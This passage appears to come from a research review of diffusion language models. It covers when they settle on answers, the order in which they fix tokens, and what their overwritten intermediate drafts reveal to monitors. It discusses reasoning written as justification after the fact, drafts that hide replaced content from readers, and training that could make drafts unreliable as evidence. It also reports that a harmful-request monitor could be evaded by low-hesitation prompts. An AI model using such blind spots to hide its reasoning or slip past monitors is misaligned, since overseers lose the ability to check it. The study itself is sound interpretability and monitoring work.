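Asking for the answer first reduced LLaDA's overall accuracy on this test from 69.0 to 57.3 percent. When Yu and colleagues also made it fill the canvas strictly from left to right, so that it had to place the answer almost immediately, accuracy dropped to 47.2 percent. The accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B, an autoregressive model, fell from 91.8 to 29.4 percent when it had to answer first. LLaDA clearly benefits from being able to leave the answer until later, so the text it fills in before then very likely helps it reach the answer.

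A more direct test would alter or remove the reasoning while the answer is still blank, but nobody seems to have published one for a diffusion model. Two experiments come close, though neither separates the reasoning from the answer. *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes blanking out tokens partway through generation. Over three runs, this affected the outcome most during a period after the start. *Denoising Time Matters* (2026) reports that, on 100 prompts, disturbing the early steps changed the meaning of the text, while disturbing later ones mostly changed its wording.

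Tests that corrupt the reasoning can also mislead. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) finds that language models tend to follow an answer stated in their reasoning even when it contradicts their correct calculation. If an experiment changes the last line of the working from 17 to 18 and the final answer changes too, the model may only have copied the 18. Changing an earlier number, such as the 12 in Tom's sum, would be a better test.

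### How DiffusionGemma corrects an answer or gets stuck with it

DiffusionGemma can change an answer it has already accepted. Engels and colleagues asked it how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, and told it to answer before giving its reasoning. At step 4, its top prediction was 9, with moderate confidence. Over the next three steps, it filled in the reasoning, including the square roots of 400 and 800, and changed the answer to 8 with much higher confidence. Engels and colleagues call this retroactive self-correction. An autoregressive model could not have changed the 9, so the reasoning that followed would have had to either support it or contradict it.

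The example is ambiguous because either answer can be correct. Counting the squares of 21 to 28 gives 8, but 400 is the square of 20, so 9 is correct if "between" includes the endpoints. The model may have corrected a miscount or switched to a different reading of the question. In either case, the answer changed after the reasoning appeared, which is hard to explain if the reasoning had no effect on it. The finished text gives the 8 first and shows no sign that 9 was ever the model's leading answer.

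Self-correction doesn't always happen. Engels and colleagues also saw DiffusionGemma lock in an early answer, along with the text around it, before the reasoning had converged. This was common when a different answer would have taken a different number of tokens. Replacing 9 with 12, for example, moves everything after it one place to the right, so the model would have to revise all those positions together. But the model also locked in early answers when no shift was needed. Engels and colleagues suggest the model may be able to correct itself only while it remains uncertain enough about the answer.

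In LLaDA, an answer is fixed once the sampler places it, whereas in DiffusionGemma it stays only if the network keeps predicting it, perhaps because the surrounding text has already adapted to it. Reasoning that forms around an answer already in place could be a justification after the fact, and it might look no different from reasoning that led to the answer.

Engels and colleagues describe individual cases and don't say how often the model corrects itself or gets stuck. They also asked for the answer first, whereas in thinking mode the reasoning comes first and usually fills earlier canvases, which the model can't rewrite to fit its answer. The model could still lean towards an answer from the beginning, as autoregressive models often do.

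### Autoregressive models also settle early

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tried to predict an autoregressive model's final answer before it wrote any reasoning. They tested five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on questions with two possible answers. For each model, they averaged the internal activations just before the reasoning began, once over the questions it went on to answer "yes" and once over those it went on to answer "no". They predicted the answer to a new question by checking which average its activations resembled more.

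The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B. The last column is the chance that the method ranks a random "yes" question above a random "no" question, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | How well activations predict the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4 | 87.8 | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8 | 88.6 | 0.996 |
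| Judging claims about sport | 77.8 | 89.0 | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4 | 89.6 | 0.878 |

The answer was hardest to predict on logical deduction, where reasoning helped the most. It was also hard to predict on that task for the other four models, with scores between 0.69 and 0.78. This resembles the pattern in LLaDA, where early answers are common on questions that need little reasoning.

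On the sports questions, Gemma's activations predicted its answer almost perfectly. But when Cox and colleagues replaced its reasoning with an ellipsis in 50 runs that had ended correctly, 52 percent of the answers changed, compared with no more than 20 percent in most other combinations of model and task. A model can start with a strong leaning and still need its reasoning to reach the answer, so Li and colleagues' figures alone can't show that a diffusion model's reasoning has no effect on its answer.

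Cox and colleagues could also push a model towards the wrong answer by altering its activations as it wrote. Sometimes it invented facts to support that answer, such as claiming that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. At other times it stated the facts correctly but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. With one model trained specifically to reason, they could partly predict the answer but rarely change it.

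Other recent work on autoregressive models suggests the same. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites one study that found models often commit to an answer early in their chain of thought, and another that found reasoning had less and less influence on the answer after the first 70 to 85 percent of the chain.

None of these experiments shows whether diffusion models settle on answers earlier than autoregressive ones. Cox and colleagues looked for the answer before the model wrote any reasoning, while Li and colleagues looked at the halfway point, after 128 passes, when the canvas was already half full. The tasks also differ, since a yes-or-no judgement about sport is easier to make in one pass than a sum with several steps. A fair comparison would give the same problems to a matched pair such as Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma and test both before any reasoning appears.

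## The order in which tokens are fixed

Placing an answer before its reasoning is one way to depart from left-to-right writing. A diffusion model can in principle fix its tokens in any order, but the models that researchers have measured tend to fix them in reading order, some moderately and others strongly.

### How DiffusionGemma accepts tokens

In *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) attached a recorder to DiffusionGemma's sampler to log, for each position, the first round in which the sampler accepted a token. The recorder did not change how the sampler worked. They used 20 prompts for each of six kinds of task and ran every prompt five times, for a total of 600 generations.

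To measure order they used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of tokens in a text. A pair is in order if the sampler accepted the left-hand token first, out of order if it accepted the right-hand token first, and tied if it accepted both in the same round. The correlation is

τ = (share in order − share out of order) / √(1 − share tied)

Strict left-to-right writing scores 1, strict right-to-left writing scores −1, and a random order scores about 0.

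| Task | τ | In order (%) | Tied (%) | Out of order (%) | Tokens per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 0.51 | 58 | 28 | 14 | 25.5 |
| Completing code (HumanEval) | 0.43 | 41 | 49 | 10 | 23.0 |
| Writing code (MBPP) | 0.60 | 68 | 19 | 13 | 19.8 |
| Short factual answers | 0.46 | 41 | 50 | 9 | 5.8 |
| Open-ended instructions | 0.50 | 68 | 11 | 21 | 12.6 |
| JSON | −0.04 | 13 | 72 | 15 | 8.5 |

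Asaria and colleagues report averages for the correlations, the ties and the tokens per round. Applying the formula to those averages gives the approximate shares in order and out of order.

The correlations exaggerate the difference between arithmetic and code completion. In both, about 80 percent of the pairs that weren't tied were in order. Code completion scores lower only because the sampler accepted more of its tokens together. JSON, a format for structured data, does differ from both. Nearly three quarters of its pairs were tied, and only about half of the rest were in order. Its braces, quotation marks and field names probably follow so directly from the prompt that the sampler can accept them in any position.

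The record doesn't show what happened within a round, because the model predicts all the tokens of a batch in one pass and the recorder logs no detail within that pass. In arithmetic, a batch averages 25 tokens, enough to hold the whole sum about Tom's pens twice. The network might work through those tokens from left to right in its layers, or in some other way, and the log would look the same.

As a control, Asaria and colleagues calculated the score of an imaginary sampler that accepts 16 tokens per round in strict order. It scored between 0.94 and 0.96 on arithmetic, both kinds of code and open-ended instructions, far above DiffusionGemma's actual scores. They attribute much of the gap to ties. By the formula, though, ties alone would lower the arithmetic score only from 1 to 0.85, so most of the drop to 0.51 comes from pairs that were out of order. The control is uninformative for short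 factual answers because most of such an answer fits into a single block of 16, and the imaginary sampler scores only 0.41, less than DiffusionGemma did.

The model seems to fix tokens roughly from left to right, jumping about mostly within short stretches of text. Asaria and colleagues grouped neighbouring tokens into bins, dated each bin by its first acceptance, and calculated the correlation between bins. For arithmetic, it rose from 0.59 with bins of 4 tokens to 0.64, 0.70, 0.79 and 0.91 as the bins doubled in size up to 64. The 0.91 rests on little data, since a canvas holds only four bins of 64 and therefore at most six pairs. An earlier, smaller run had led Asaria and colleagues to think that the model worked in natural blocks of 16, but they withdrew that claim because the correlation rose smoothly, with no jump at 16.

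Because the sampler sometimes withdraws an acceptance, they counted only the first one. The correlations changed little when they excluded every generation with a withdrawal.

They also checked whether the model's uncertainty when it accepted tokens predicted mistakes. In arithmetic it did. The lowest-entropy third of generations were all correct, compared with 62 percent of the highest-entropy third. Factual answers showed no such relation. Their remark that the model accepts tokens at entropies far below its limit looks like a misreading. They compare the average entropy of a token, 0.002 to 0.012, with the limit of 0.1, but that limit applies to the total for a step, so a batch of 25 tokens must average about 0.004 or less.

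### Length first, then the skeleton

Asaria and colleagues had to exclude padding from their count. The sampler accepts the end-of-text tokens that follow the response before it accepts the response itself, so including padding lowered the correlation to about −0.9, as if the model wrote backwards. This order also means that DiffusionGemma fixes the approximate length of its text before the words.

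Engels and colleagues found this too when they asked the model to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After one denoising step it gave padding a probability of nearly 100 percent at every position beyond 55, although most of the words were still undecided. The finished response had 50 tokens. If pᵢ is the probability that position i holds padding, the length the model expects is

expected length = Σ (1 − pᵢ)

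summed over the canvas. Suppose the model is certain of text at the first 48 positions, gives padding a probability of one half at the next four, and is certain of padding after that. The expected length is then 48 + 2 = 50. Engels and colleagues varied the number of sentences they asked for, and the estimate after one step closely tracked the length of the finished response. Two steps later it was almost exact.

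In this test, the prompt largely indicates how long the output should be. On a hard problem, the model would have to estimate how much working it needs before doing any, and the researchers didn't measure how well it does that.

Zhong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, saw something similar in the 100-billion-parameter version of LLaDA2.0. In every kind of task, the model fixed tokens in a less left-to-right order in the last block. They think the model places the end-of-text token and then fills in the words before it.

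DiffusionGemma can write code out of reading order. Engels and colleagues asked it for a Python function that returns the longest contiguous subarray of a list. The model began with the introductory sentence, the function's name and the markers around the code, then wrote the main loop. It filled in the tracking variables and comments after that, although they stand above the loop in the finished function. Engels and colleagues saw this skeleton-first pattern across many code prompts but don't say how often it occurs.

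This is compatible with the correlation of 0.60 for writing code, the highest of the six tasks. With about 13 percent of pairs out of order, the model can write a function mostly in order and still write the loop before its comments. Those few pairs may matter most to a reader. An autoregressive model writes a comment above a loop before the loop itself, so the comment could have guided the code, but DiffusionGemma may have added the comment to describe a loop it had already written.

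### Measuring how autoregressive a model is

The most widely used measures come from Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DiffuCoder*, who trained a 7-billion-parameter diffusion model on 130 billion tokens of code. For a sampler that places one token per step, they define two scores:

- Local AR-ness@k is the share of steps at which the new token directly continues a run of k tokens that the model has just placed in consecutive order.
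- Global AR-ness@k is the share of steps at which the new token goes into one of the k leftmost blanks.

An autoregressive model has local and global scores of 100 percent. Suppose a model fills five positions in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. It fills the leftmost blank at four of the five steps, so its global score at k = 1 is 80 percent. Only one of its four moves, from 1 to 2, goes to the next position, so its local score is low. Kendall's correlation is 0.8, since one pair in ten is out of order.

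The choice of k strongly affects the global score. Li and colleagues set it to 1 in their work on parallel decoding, while *Simple Self-Conditioning Adaptation for Masked Diffusion Models* uses 4. *Rethinking the Generation Order of Block Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same measures block by block. In a block of 32 tokens, a random order would score about 13 percent at k = 1 and 37 percent at k = 4. Zhong and colleagues object to the measure for this reason, and because it mixes up order with the number of tokens per step.

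Gong and colleagues compared LLaDA with two models converted from autoregressive ones, Dream on arithmetic and DiffuCoder on code. Each model wrote 512 tokens in 512 steps over the whole canvas. All of them scored above 50 percent on both measures, and the converted models were more left-to-right than LLaDA. LLaDA did not start as an autoregressive model, so part of the left-to-right tendency must come from its training text or from the sampler.

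Gong and colleagues found a likely cause of the left-to-right order in the first step. When the whole response is still blank, the model's confidence is highest just after the prompt and drops steeply further along. A sampler that keeps the most confident predictions therefore starts at the left, and each token it places makes the model more confident about the next position. They call this an "entropy sink" and say that its underlying cause needs more study.

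The order also depends on the task, the sampling settings and training. Code had a lower average global score than arithmetic, its scores varied more, and the model sometimes left early blanks until much later. Raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, from 0.2 to 1.2 made both the order and the choice of words more varied. The model became more left-to-right on its first pass through high-quality data and less so on later passes, while its test scores improved. Reinforcement learning made it even less left-to-right.

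LLaDA2.0 follows left-to-right order more closely than DiffusionGemma. Zhong and colleagues ran its 100-billion-parameter version on 58 benchmarks. Within blocks, they found correlations above 0.8 between a token's position and when it was fixed for mathematics, reasoning and code, and lower values for language understanding and agent tasks. They used a version of Kendall's measure that doesn't adjust for ties, on which DiffusionGemma would score only about 0.43 for arithmetic. The gap is large, although the tests and samplers differ.

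Even LLaDA2.0 briefly departed from this order at certain points, such as paragraph breaks and the change from reasoning to the final answer. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the model is planning the layout of the next passage. But they also found that the tokens it places together are mostly line breaks, punctuation and stock phrases. These are easy to predict and tend to cluster at such points, which would explain the departures at least as well.

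### Whether free order harms reasoning

*The Flexibility Trap*, from a team at Tsinghua University and Alibaba, argues that diffusion models are worse at general reasoning when they can fix tokens in any order. The team ran LLaDA and two similar models with the usual rule of keeping the most confident prediction, and again strictly from left to right. Both methods fixed one token per step, for 256 tokens. The team counted how many problems each model solved at least once in k attempts. Reinforcement learning can reward only solutions that the model sometimes finds, so the count for a large k suggests how much such training could improve the model.

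The results for LLaDA, in percent, include a third run with a random order:

| Order | GSM8K, 1 try | GSM8K, 128 tries | MATH-500, 1 try | MATH-500, 128 tries | HumanEval, 1 try | HumanEval, 128 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident first | 78.6 | 97.0 | 30.4 | 71.4 | 40.5 | 67.1 |
| Left to right | 78.0 | 99.0 | 27.9 | 75.6 | 34.5 | 83.0 |
| Random | 43.3 | 97.5 | 14.1 | 70.6 | 12.4 | 64.9 |

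The flexible order did slightly better on a single try, which is what most users get, but left-to-right order did better over many tries, especially in programming. After 1,024 attempts at each HumanEval problem, 21.3 percent of the problems (about 35) had been solved only in left-to-right order and 0.6 percent (one problem) only in the flexible order. Larger blocks, which give the sampler more freedom over the order, steadily reduced the number of problems solved in 8, 32 or 128 tries.

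The team traces this to words such as "Therefore", "Thus" and "Since". A solution can often go several ways at these words, so the model is uncertain about them. A left-to-right sampler has to choose one immediately, and repeated attempts go in different directions. A sampler that fills in the most confident predictions first skips the connective, writes the easier words after it, and returns to it later. By then the surrounding text has nearly determined which connective fits, and the model's entropy at that position has dropped sharply.

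If that account is right, a reader can also learn less from the text about how the model reached its conclusion. A model that fills in tokens in order of confidence may write the conclusion first and add "therefore" later to join it to the line before, so the word doesn't necessarily mark the point at which the model drew the conclusion.

The case that free order does harm is weaker. The team's best evidence is a training method that applies reinforcement learning to LLaDA as if it were an autoregressive model. This method raised the GSM8K score to 89.1 percent, while the same training with a fixed random order reached 82.2. But DCoLT, which trains the model to choose its own order, scores within a point of the left-to-right method on GSM8K and nearly 10 points above it on HumanEval. The comparison is inexact because DCoLT adds a network to the model. Gong and colleagues found that DiffuCoder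 solved more problems in ten tries at the higher temperature, when its order was looser.

The "free" order in these experiments was also limited, because the sampler had to finish each block of 32 tokens before starting the next. This may be why Yeom and colleagues, who let LLaDA choose from a wider range of positions, found that pushing it towards left-to-right order did help on a single try. A bad order across the whole response, with the answer fixed before the working, seems to do more harm than a bad order within a line or two.

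Developers can train a diffusion model to reason from left to right and still run it in parallel. On MBPP, the trained model's lead over the original LLaDA grew from 10.6 points at one token per step to 25.5 points at about five tokens per step.

### What the order can show

The choice of which tokens to fix first affects reasoning. In *SetCommit*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) stopped a model partway through GSM8K problems and continued from the same draft in several ways, fixing the same number of tokens each time but at different positions. Fixing tokens that were spread out, instead of the most confident ones, which tend to cluster, raised accuracy by 4.3 points on average. The gain was 10.4 points when an eighth of the process was complete and zero at the halfway mark. Revealing one token also changed the prediction next to it about three times as much as a prediction 32 positions away,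 so local disorder occurs among the tokens that depend on one another most.

The order in which a sampler accepts tokens can differ from the order in which the network predicts them. Suppose DiffusionGemma writes the sum about Tom's pens and the sampler accepts every token strictly from left to right, so the correlation between position and acceptance order is 1. The model may still have had 17 as its top prediction for the final number since the second step. Self-conditioning passes that prediction to every later step, where it can influence the 12 and the operators before the sampler accepts any of them. The log would then look like a left-to-right derivation, even though the model already had the answer. Something like this happens in LLaDA, whose predicted answer often settles early even when the sampler fills the blocks in order. Asaria and colleagues also warn that a high correlation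 doesn't prove left-to-right reasoning.

If a sampler accepts tokens out of order, that is weak evidence that the model reasons out of order. For example, when the sampler accepts an equals sign before the numbers around it, this shows only that the model has predicted that the line will contain an equation.

A log of the step at which each token was accepted is more informative for LLaDA than for DiffusionGemma, because DiffusionGemma carries unplaced predictions from one step to the next in its blends and LLaDA does not. For DiffusionGemma, it would be better to record the step at which each position's top prediction last changed, though this would still show only when the prediction settled, not what caused it to settle.

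The order between canvases is certain, because each canvas is final before the next one starts. In a chain of thought of 16 canvases, about 94 percent of token pairs lie in different canvases. If the order within each canvas were as loose as in Asaria and colleagues' arithmetic problems, the correlation over the whole text would still be about 0.97. The remaining 6 percent of pairs are close together, and they include most pairs of tokens within any single step of an argument.

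## What intermediate drafts show that the finished text does not

The finished text doesn't show which candidate words the model replaced or the order in which it changed them. Sometimes the model used one of those words to work out the rest of the text before replacing it. A log of when the sampler accepted a word at each position doesn't show the earlier candidates either.

### A digit that the model uses and then replaces

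In the clearest case, Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a sequence in which each number is calculated from earlier ones, as in the Fibonacci sequence, and to write "Gold" in place of the last digit whenever a number ended in 3. This is difficult because the model needs the original number to calculate the next one but must not leave it in the finished text. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an autoregressive model, can't do the task without a chain of thought.

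Suppose the sequence starts 4, 5, 9 and each term is the sum of the two before it. The numbers here are invented, but DiffusionGemma often solved the task in this order:

| Stage | The model's top predictions |
|---|---|
| It writes the plain digit | 4, 5, 9, 14, 23 … |
| It fills in the later terms | 4, 5, 9, 14, 23, 37, 60, 97 |
| It replaces the digit | 4, 5, 9, 14, 2Gold, 37, 60, 97 |

Engels and colleagues call this intermediate-context reasoning. The model didn't always complete the last stage. Sometimes "Gold" rose to second or third place among the predictions but never overtook "3", perhaps for the same reason that the model can get stuck with an early answer.

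An autoregressive model with a chain of thought could write the plain numbers first and then convert them, and a reader would see both versions. DiffusionGemma also produced both versions, but in the same positions, so the second overwrote the first.

A reader loses very little in this case, because the prompt states the rule and anyone can turn "2Gold" back into 23. The loss would matter more if the model had replaced a plan, or a fact that the reader couldn't reconstruct. Engels and colleagues conclude only that monitoring could "in principle" require access to the drafts.

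They also describe the 3 as causally necessary for the later terms, but their evidence is the order in which the predictions appeared. In the invented sequence, the network could get 37 from 9 + 14 + 14, without using the digit it had written. A direct test would change the 3 to a 4 partway through and check whether 37 became 38.

### Words without a settled place

Early drafts can also show that the model has settled on a word but not on its position. Engels and colleagues asked a model for a function that checks whether brackets are balanced. Before the text settled, the model gave the word "bracket" some probability at many neighbouring positions in the function's description, and it spread line breaks over an even wider stretch. The researchers call this token smearing. If a word is certain to appear once and five positions are equally likely, the model gives it a probability of 20 percent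 at each. A draft that reads "bracket bracket bracket" may therefore reflect only uncertainty about where the word goes.

Smearing is possible only if the model can guess a word before it has settled the text leading up to it. Each number in a Collatz sequence is calculated from the previous one, which is halved if it is even, or tripled and increased by one if it is odd. When DiffusionGemma continued such a sequence, it couldn't guess more than one number ahead, and no smearing appeared. The absence of smearing may be a useful sign that the model is working through a calculation in order.

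A larger version, sequence smearing, appeared in the squares problem, before the model changed its answer from 9 to 8. At step 3, the predictions were a roughly equal mixture of two sentences. One had a two-digit answer, most likely 12, and the other had a one-digit answer. Each digit takes up a position, so everything after the answer stood one place further right in the first sentence. With simplified wording, the two candidates looked like this:

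| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit answer | 1 | 2 | square | numbers |
| One-digit answer | 9 | square | numbers | between |

By step 4, the model had settled on the one-digit version. Taking the most likely token at each position in the step-3 draft could have produced "9 2 square between", which belongs to neither sentence. Saving all the probabilities wouldn't fully solve this because, as with "New City", they don't show which tokens belong together.

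Engels and colleagues compare this to beam search, a method that extends several partial texts at once and drops the weaker ones. They find it "somewhat concerning", since a reader may struggle to reconstruct the alternatives. But in this example the model was mainly determining how much space the answer needed. They suspect that DiffusionGemma can also hold two sequences with quite different meanings at once, but found no convincing evidence.

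### How often DiffusionGemma withdraws an acceptance

Asaria and colleagues counted how often DiffusionGemma's sampler withdrew an accepted position, returning it to the unsettled state. They found 4,524 withdrawals in their 600 generations, an average of 7.5 per generation. The median was only 2, and 220 generations had none, so a minority of generations account for most of the total.

A withdrawal doesn't necessarily mean that the model now predicts a different word. A small rise in entropy can be enough to drop a position, and because the blend still contains the model's guess, the same word may return a step later. The count also misses cases where a position stays accepted but the sampler draws a different word for it.

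Asaria and colleagues logged positions and entropies, so their record doesn't show whether a word changed or confidence only dropped briefly. To find real revisions, researchers would have to compare the top prediction at each position from one step to the next, as Engels and his team did in the "Gold" example.

### Remasking and token editing

Some developers are making masked models revise more, which increases the amount of text the reader never sees. *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) introduced ReMDM, a sampler that can change tokens after they are placed, which LLaDA does not allow. It works with models that are already trained.

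At each step, ReMDM gives every placed token a small probability, σ, of becoming blank again. It then fills extra blanks to make up for the loss. Suppose 50 of 100 positions are full and the schedule calls for 60 after the next step. With σ = 0.1, the sampler blanks about 5 of the 50 and fills about 15 of the original blanks, which gives 45 + 15 = 60. If α is the share of positions that are full before the step and α′ the share after it, the chance of filling a blank is

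(α′ − (1 − σ)α) / (1 − α)

The share of blanks at each stage stays the same as in ordinary masked diffusion, which is why the network needs no new training.

In an example from Wang and colleagues, the sampler has written "She sell". If it later blanks either word, the network can replace it with a word that fits the other.

For long runs, the sampler first fills 90 percent of the canvas in the ordinary way. It then holds the canvas at that level for half of the total steps, while it keeps blanking and re-predicting tokens, and finally fills the rest. Each token has a 2 percent chance of being blanked at each step of the middle phase. In a run of 4,096 steps, each position is blanked about 37 times, which discards some 38,000 tokens for a text of 1,024. Many of the replacements will be identical to the tokens they replace, but nobody can tell how many from the finished text.

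Remasking greatly improved general writing. Wang and colleagues used MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing. Without remasking, their masked model scored 0.042 with 1,024 steps and 0.035 with 4,096, so extra steps didn't help. With remasking, it scored 0.403 with 1,024 steps and 0.656 with 4,096. An autoregressive model of the same design scored 0.760.

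Remasking helped much less on reasoning. With answers of at most 32 tokens, it raised LLaDA 8B's score on Countdown from 45.2 to 46.1 percent. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that revision helps mainly when a model can tell a better draft from a worse one. Remasking gives the model a chance to correct an error, but the model still has to recognise it.

Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA2.1*, let the model replace one token with another directly, without a blank in between. The sampler uses two thresholds:

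- It fills a blank if the probability of the top prediction exceeds the first threshold.
- It replaces an existing token if the network prefers a different one and the probability of that one exceeds the second threshold.

During training, the network learns both to fill blanks and to restore words that the training program has replaced with random ones.

Editing lets the sampler write a rough draft quickly and repair it later. With a low first threshold, the 100-billion-parameter version placed 5.9 tokens per pass and averaged 72.3 across a wide set of benchmarks, while LLaDA2.0 had averaged 72.4 at 3.1 tokens per pass. More cautious settings raised the newer model's score to 73.5 but cut its speed to 3.6 tokens per pass. If the first threshold is too low, the drafts "stutter", repeating short phrases that later edits only partly remove.

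Another option, multi-block editing, matters more to anyone reading the finished text because it lets the model revise completed blocks in light of later ones. It raised the average score across ten benchmarks from 70.7 to 72.7 but slowed generation modestly. On AIME 2025, the score rose from 63.3 to 70.0 percent, which is only two more problems out of 30.

In DiffusionGemma's output, an earlier finished canvas was always written before a later one. Multi-block editing removes that guarantee, so a line of reasoning at the top of the text may have been written after the conclusion. A reader would need the saved drafts to find out.

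### Right answers that the model overwrites

Revision can also make an answer worse. *Time Is a Feature* measures how often LLaDA's discarded drafts contained the right answer. The team read off an answer at every denoising step and counted a problem as "ever correct" if any of those answers was right. They also tried to recover lost answers by taking a weighted vote over the answers from a single run, with the last step's answer weighted well over a hundred times as heavily as the first's.

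The table gives the results for LLaDA 8B, in percent of problems solved. SVAMP is a set of simple arithmetic word problems.

| Problems | Length in tokens | Final answer | Ever correct | Vote among steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 128 | 68.5 | 80.5 | 70.1 |
| GSM8K | 512 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 78.9 |
| MATH-500 | 128 | 27.4 | 40.2 | 28.4 |
| MATH-500 | 512 | 35.8 | 47.2 | 36.2 |
| SVAMP | 128 | 84.0 | 91.3 | 86.0 |
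| SVAMP | 512 | 84.7 | 86.7 | 84.7 |
| Countdown | 128 | 20.3 | 28.1 | 25.0 |
| Countdown | 512 | 16.4 | 21.1 | 16.4 |

On GSM8K with short responses, LLaDA reached the right answer and then lost it in 12 percent of the problems. The vote recovered only 1.6 points of that. The "ever correct" figure overstates what the drafts could add, because picking out the right draft requires already knowing the answer, and a model that changes its guess often has more chances to hit the right one by luck. Giving every step an equal vote often produced worse results than taking the answer from the last draft, which is usually the best one. On Countdown with 512 tokens, equal voting lowered accuracy from 16.4 to 11.3 percent.

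How much the answer changed between drafts was more informative than any single draft. The team grouped each run's answers by meaning and calculated the entropy of the groups, which is zero if the answer never changes. Runs that ended correctly tended to have lower entropy.

In one experiment, reinforcement learning rewarded LLaDA for keeping its answer stable, whether or not the answer was right. This raised Countdown accuracy by an average of 24.7 points over three response lengths. Rewarding correct answers instead raised it by 15.1 points.

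The gain is impressive, but this kind of training could make the drafts less reliable as evidence. If developers reward a model for keeping its drafts steady, it may learn to do so even when it is uncertain, and people could no longer rely on changes between drafts as a sign of trouble. The trained model's answers became steadier, although it still overwrote some correct ones.

### Detectors built on the trajectory

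A model hallucinates when it states something false that sounds plausible. Chang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *TraceDet*, looked for signs of this in the trajectories of LLaDA and Dream, and print three examples:

- Asked for the most common human blood type, the model wavered between A and O and settled on A. The correct answer was O. One draft began "A>A>A blood blood blood blood O O O O".
- Asked for the star of the comedy *Life's Too Short*, it went from Hugh Mack to "Tom F" to Tom Hardy. The correct answer was Warwick Davis.
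- Asked for the capital of the United States between 1785 and 1790, it gave Philadelphia from an early step to the end. The correct answer was New York.

The first two trajectories contain a warning that the finished sentence lacks. The third contains no visible disagreement, so saved drafts would have given a reader no information beyond the final answer.

TraceDet uses the entropy of the diffusion model's prediction at each position and step, not the words in the drafts. One small network selects the steps that seem most informative, and a second estimates from those steps whether the answer is false. TraceDet trains the two networks together on labelled answers, with a penalty for selecting too many steps.

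Chang and colleagues score each detector by the chance that it ranks a random false answer as more suspicious than a random true one, so guessing would score 50 percent. Averaged over three sets of questions, TraceDet scored 72.0 percent for LLaDA and 80.8 for Dream, compared with 63.2 and 69.8 for the best of the methods designed for autoregressive models. TraceDet's advantage was smallest on HotpotQA, where it might have been most useful for studying reasoning because the questions require combining several facts. It scored 66.1 percent there for LLaDA in one setting, compared with 65.0 for the best alternative, though the gap for Dream was much larger.

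Among later detectors that use the trajectory, *DynHD* (2026) learns how uncertainty should normally develop for a given question and checks for departures from that pattern. *DeMTS* (2026) treats the measurements at each position as a set of related time series. *TRACESTEER* (2026) goes beyond detection by using earlier predictions to adjust the network's activations during generation.

*TRE* (2026), a much simpler method, matches or beats TraceDet without any training. It uses the entropy of each token when the sampler first reveals it, and gives more weight to later steps. Much of the useful signal may therefore be in how confident the model was when it placed each token, particularly late in the process, and a detector may not need most of the earlier drafts.

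*D²-Monitor* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) monitors for harmful requests using the network's internal vectors, which it averages over all positions at each step. A linear probe, which is little more than a weighted sum of the numbers in the averaged vector, classifies each step as harmful or harmless. Steps close to the boundary between the two classes count as hesitation.

If few steps show hesitation, the monitor takes a majority vote of all the steps. Otherwise, it gives a larger probe all the steps from the first hesitation to the last. This split makes sense because the linear probe did about 30 points worse on the trajectories with the most hesitation than on those with none.

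The scores below are for the instruction-following version of LLaDA on WildGuardMix, a set of harmful and harmless prompts. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 100.

| Monitor | F1 |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, last step only | 86.6 |
| Linear probe, average of all steps | 87.6 |
| Best larger probe that reads every step of every case | 87.9 |
| D²-Monitor | 89.5 |

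Reading all the steps instead of the last one helped only slightly, and with LLaDA 1.5 it lowered the linear probe's score. Using hesitation to pick out the hard cases helped more. As with the maths problems, the trajectory seems most useful as a sign of uncertainty.

The monitor uses at most 0.93 million parameters per case on average. A billion-parameter language model trained for the same job scored 89.9 on the same prompts. The monitor did less well on unfamiliar data. After training on WildGuardMix, it scored between 71.6 and 75.3 on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations, while the language model scored 80.4. Liu and colleagues warn that an attacker could write prompts that cause little hesitation and so avoid the larger probe.

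These tests are only indirectly relevant to hidden reasoning. Whether a request is harmful depends on the prompt, which a monitor could read directly. The tests did not check whether the model had considered something in a draft and then removed it.

### Whether the drafts are a usable record

An autoregressive model that writes a long chain of thought often leaves its failed attempts in the text, followed by a correction. When a diffusion model overwrites a failed attempt, the draft may therefore preserve only what an autoregressive model would have left in its text, not the extra record that the optimistic reading assumes. The "Gold" example is like this, since the plain numbers would have appeared in an ordinary chain of thought.

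Storage isn't a serious obstacle if developers are selective about what they save. The table shows the estimated space needed for a DiffusionGemma answer with thinking, which averages 16 canvases, at 12 steps per canvas. The estimates assume 18 bits for each token and 16 for each probability or score.

| What to save at every position | One step | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| The top token | 576 bytes | 0.1 megabytes |
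| The top eight tokens and their probabilities | 8.7 kilobytes | 1.7 megabytes |
| The network's score for every token in the vocabulary | 134 megabytes | 26 gigabytes |

The second option is probably enough, since DiffusionGemma's benchmark scores hold up with eight-token blends. Saving only the canvas would lose the model's guesses at unaccepted positions.

The drafts are about twelve times as long as the finished answer, and reading them takes much more effort than storing them. But much of the text is repeated. *CreditDecoding* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues) found that masked models often predict the right token several steps before they are confident enough to place it, so a monitor could save a lot of effort by reading only what changes between drafts.

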